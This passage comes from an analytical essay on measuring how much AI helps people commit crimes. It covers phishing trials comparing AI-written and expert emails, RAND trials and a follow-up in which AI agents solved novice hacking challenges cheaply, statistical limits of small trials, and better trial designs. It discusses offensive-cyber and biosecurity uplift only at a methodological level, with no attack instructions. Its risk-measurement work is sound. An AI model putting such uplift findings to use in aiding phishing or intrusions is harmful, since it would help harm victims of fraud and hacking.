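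For an attacker who can already write a good phishing email, the better comparison is between AI and the experts, whose emails had equal click rates. With only about 25 people per group, though, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −28 to 28 percentage points. The trial was large enough to show that both kinds of email got more clicks than the spam, but too small to show that AI was as good as the experts.

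AI may have made a bigger difference to the time and money needed to produce each email. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research and write a personalised email by hand, based on four attempts, while the AI system produced one for about four cents. At those rates, emails for 100 targets would take about 57 hours to write by hand, or cost about $4 with AI. In the risk models' terms, this would mainly be volume uplift.

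Even this saving depends on what the attacker would have done otherwise. The experts in the trial sent the same email to everyone in their group and got the same click rate as the AI emails. An attacker targeting a single university department could do the same, and AI would save him very little. Heiding and colleagues point out that one email is unlikely to work as well on a large and varied list of targets, where automated personalisation should help more.

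*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) separates the effect of personalisation from that of authorship by using only AI-written messages. Participants rated the most personalised messages 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised on a 100-point scale. This is a fairly small gain, about a quarter of the typical variation between ratings. But participants rated the messages and said whether they would open the link as part of a study, and people may respond differently to messages they receive while busy.

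A click does not always lead to a loss either, since the person may become suspicious of the next page or a bank may stop the payment. Heiding and colleagues had also told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more willing to click. On the other hand, 41 of the 101 participants showed no sign of activity during the study, so some may never have opened the email.

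### From volunteers to offenders

Trials answer a narrow question well. A crime estimate requires several further assumptions, some of which would raise the uplift and others lower it.

The most obvious assumption in applying these trials to real-world misuse is that volunteers behave like offenders. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers studying misuse have to recruit stand-ins, such as students or professionals, because they can't recruit the people they want to study. A volunteer paid by the hour may keep trying at a task that a criminal would abandon for something easier. But a criminal may also have months instead of eight hours, as well as accomplices and ready-made tools from a forum. Those advantages would help with or without AI, so it is unclear whether a criminal's uplift would be larger or smaller than a volunteer's.

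Participants' skill with AI also affects uplift. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to AI might show little uplift at first but do much better after six months of practice. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

A trial also covers only the methods its designers chose. Even if AI doesn't help novices complete three particular attack chains, it may still help them with a fourth.

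#### Results that age before publication

By the time a trial is published, people are almost always using newer models than the ones it tested. RAND published the results of its trial on 28 May 2026, but the strongest models in it dated from August 2025. If METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months held throughout those nine months, time horizons would have grown nearly sixfold.

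RAND's own follow-up, published four weeks later, showed how much this mattered. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act as agents. Using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

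Nearly all of the trial's participants failed the harder challenges. By April 2026, before RAND published the trial, anyone who could install Claude Code could probably solve them. A policymaker who read only the first report in May would have had a badly outdated picture of what novices could do.

The follow-up does not show that novices could rob real companies just as easily. The challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may be helping defenders too. Breaking in is also only one part of a crime. In the forum evidence from early 2026, beginners built programs with Claude but then couldn't make money from them.

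#### Tasks that almost everyone fails

The most worrying tasks are often so difficult that hardly anyone in either group succeeds. Suppose 1% of people can complete an attack without AI and 2% with it. Doubling the number of successful attackers would matter a great deal, but a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

A trial in which every participant fails does not rule out many successes in a larger group. If none of 39 novices with AI completes an attack, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, which would mean up to 700 successes among 10,000 people who tried.

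#### People who would never have tried

AI may persuade more people to attempt attacks, but a trial can't measure this because the researchers decide how many people take part. Suppose AI raises the success rate of the 100 attackers in the earlier risk-model example from 2% to 3%, and attracts 200 new attackers who do equally well. Successful attacks rise from 100 a year to 450. A trial could detect the 1.5-fold increase in the success rate, but not the 4.5-fold increase in successful attacks.

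RAND's finding on onboarding gives some reason to think AI could draw new people into crime, since it helped novices most at the point where a beginner is likely to give up. But those novices had already agreed to spend hours on the challenges, so only evidence from outside the trial, such as forum posts or arrests, can show whether this is happening.

### Designs that would tell us more

Trial results go out of date as models improve, so researchers could repeat a trial whenever much better models come out. This is expensive because they have to recruit new participants each time. They would also learn more from three groups than from two, with one group working without AI, one using an older model, and one using the newest. Comparing the newest-model group with the group without AI would give the total uplift from AI, and comparing it with the older-model group would give the contribution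 of the latest advance.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to test whether Beam helped more. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift. The trial can't establish that because it had no group working without AI, and both models could help a lot by the same amount. With ten people in each group, it could also have missed any difference between the models smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind.

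Measuring intermediate steps helps when few people finish. In the laboratory trial, results on these steps suggested a benefit that the final success rates could not show. Researchers could also give stuck participants the solution to each step after a fixed time, so that everyone attempts the later steps. Otherwise, so few people reach the end of an attack that researchers learn almost nothing about it.

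However, progress on early steps can be misleading if the bottleneck comes later. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating trials on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Such trials would also be more useful for risk models, which currently rely on experts' guesses about these tasks.

Most trials study novices, but experienced offenders may cause more of the harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that states and similarly equipped groups will gain less in relative terms, because they are already capable, but notes that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. The same could be true of ransomware gangs. If AI let 1,000 novices steal $1,000 more each, losses would rise by $1 million, while a 5% gain for a gang that already takes $100 million would add $5 million. Professional security testers would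 be a reasonable substitute for gangs in trials, but their time is expensive and detecting a 5% gain would require a very large sample.

Finally, researchers can test AI working alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. When AI alone scores highest, as it often did in Zhang and colleagues' study, the trial has probably understated what could be achieved by an offender, who could hand the whole task to the model.

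Testing agents alone is also quick and cheap, and RAND's two reports suggest a way to combine it with a trial. Participants without AI are expensive to recruit, but their results should go out of date slowly, because people's unaided skills change much more slowly than AI models do. Researchers could test these participants once on a fixed set of challenges, then run each new agent on the same challenges within days of its release. The difference between the agent's results and the participants' would be a rough estimate of the uplift available to a novice who lets the agent do the work. This works for hacking challenges but not for laboratory work, where somebody still has to handle the cells.
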